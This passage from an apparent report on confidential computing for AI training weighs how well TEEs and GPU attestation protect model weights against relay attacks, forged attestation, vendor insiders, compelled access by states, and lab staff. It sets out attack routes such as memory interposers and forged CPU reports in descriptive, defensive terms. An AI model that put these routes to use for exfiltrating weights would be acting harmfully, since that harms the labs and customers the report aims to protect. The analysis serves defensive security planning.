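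An honest driver in a confidential VM should make a GPU relay harder, because the driver agrees on encryption keys with the GPU it is checking. TEE.fail avoided that obstacle by forging the CPU's side of the evidence, so no honest driver had to be present.

In their June 2026 talk, NVIDIA's Nertney and Gilson listed binding separate parts together, to prevent relay and substitution, as a problem the industry still has to solve. Until it is solved, 72 valid GPU reports don't prove that all 72 GPUs are in the same rack.

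Network connections have a similar weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks. In such an attack, a client could verify a legitimate server but encrypt its data for a malicious one.

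The affected products include Contrast, which issues certificates to the members of a confidential cluster. A training job that uses attested TLS between workers should therefore also check that each certificate belongs to a specific machine on the job's list. This check wouldn't help if the attacker had copied a listed machine's keys.

### An insider at a firmware vendor

An engineer at NVIDIA, Intel or AMD might add a hidden flaw to firmware before the company signs it. Someone with access to the signing keys or the certificate authority could approve malicious firmware or a fake device directly.

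Attestation would accept malicious code in a release the vendor has signed, so isolation against a vendor insider depends on the vendor's code reviews and on how many employees must cooperate to sign a release. Outside audits and public logs can make an attack harder to hide.

The insider still has to get the firmware onto the right servers and the stolen weights out of the building. An ordinary update could install the firmware, but many other people might then find the malicious code. An insider who worked with a cloud administrator could target one cluster more discreetly.

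### A state that can compel a vendor or operator

A government with power over the cloud operator can order it to hand over control of the host and let technicians into the building, the two things the memory attacks require. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access, data-center insiders and tampering during delivery among the ways an attacker might install DDRop. When KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, it mentioned large-scale government surveillance as a possible route and said the attack could leave no trace.

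A government with power over the vendor could seek signed malicious firmware, as the FBI sought altered iPhone software from Apple. With that firmware, it wouldn't need an interposer.

This limits how well confidential computing can keep a country's data beyond another government's reach. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so a European customer with servers in Europe still depends on firmware signed by companies under US law. SC Media reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is among those questioning whether the technology can provide digital sovereignty.

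Confidential computing can still make a state's work harder. If the state could once have got a copy of the weights within minutes by ordering the operator to hand them over, it may now need a technician, an exploitable flaw or the vendor's cooperation. But a customer facing a determined state shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

### When the cluster's owner is the party to keep out

Some systems are designed mainly to protect against the machine's owner. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, by engineers at Manifold Labs and Intel, describes a network that rents GPUs from anonymous providers. The network is meant to keep model weights and data secret from the hardware's owners.

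The system puts NVIDIA's attestation report inside the CPU's signed report, along with a fresh random challenge. This links the two reports if the CPU has not been compromised. The key service also records the VM's IP address at its first successful attestation and rejects later requests from any other address.

These checks should stop a provider from copying the encrypted disk to another site. They are much weaker against a provider who has extracted the CPU's attestation key. That provider could put a relayed GPU report inside a forged CPU report and send both from the expected address. The paper recommends fifth- and sixth-generation Xeon processors, which Intel says TEE.fail affects. The GPUs also run in protected PCIe mode, which leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext inside a machine the provider owns.

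A laboratory guarding weights against its own staff has a better chance, because it can control the building and divide responsibilities. How much confidential computing helps depends on the employee's role:

| Role | What changes | Remaining route to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Host or scheduler administrator | Ordinary tools no longer show the VM's memory | An unpatched flaw or a technician's help |
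| Hardware technician | Memory on the modules is encrypted | An interposer and control of the host |
| Researcher who writes training code | Little | Approved code that copies the weights out |
| Person who approves images or releases keys | Nothing | A malicious approval |

The laboratory can give host administration and hardware access to different people, so an interposer attack requires two people to cooperate. It can also require two approvals for each training image and have a separate team release keys. Even then, a technician might gain control of the host through the BMC, so the separation has to cover management accounts as well as physical access.

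RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) recommends confidential computing along with measures such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights and running programs to detect insider threats. The report sorts attackers into five levels, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states. These levels fit the evidence from the memory attacks better than a single label such as "secure", because a system can stop most employees and still fail against an intelligence agency.

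Senior managers are the hardest insiders to exclude, because they can order staff to change the rules. To bind its own leadership, a laboratory would need an outside body to control key release, approve the software and inspect the machines.

### Whether the claim is still worth making

Supporters of confidential computing can point to how much less a customer has to trust. An ordinary cloud customer relies on the host's operating system, the hypervisor, every administrator who can log in, and usually the BMC. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the main benefit as separating roles, so that one party runs the chip, another secures it, and a third controls the data. An intruder who takes over a host can read the memory of an ordinary VM, but needs another flaw or someone inside the building to read the memory of a confidential VM.

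The physical attacks don't cancel that benefit. An attacker has to visit a server to install each interposer, so stealing weights from many customers at once is harder than it would be through a flaw in an ordinary hypervisor. Stolen attestation keys reduce this protection because an attacker can use them far from the original machine, but a strict list of approved CPUs restores much of it.

Critics reply that vendors sell the technology as protection from the cloud provider, which owns the building. Schneier writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester said of Battering RAM that a device costing less than 50 euros "overpowers Intel's and AMD's multi-million investments". Chuang and colleagues partly blame the companies that build products with the technology. Those companies use it to avoid trusting operators, even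 though the CPU makers rely on operators for physical security.

The phrase "trusted rack" means only that the customer depends on the rack, including firmware that no customer can read. It can sound like a finding that the rack is safe.

The critics are right about the label, but the supporters have the better argument about ordinary software attacks. Which point matters more depends on what the customer would otherwise have done. A company that already trains in the cloud gains protection by turning on confidential mode, though training runs slower. But a company may become less safe if it moves its weights from its own guarded building to someone else's data center because the rack is labeled "trusted".
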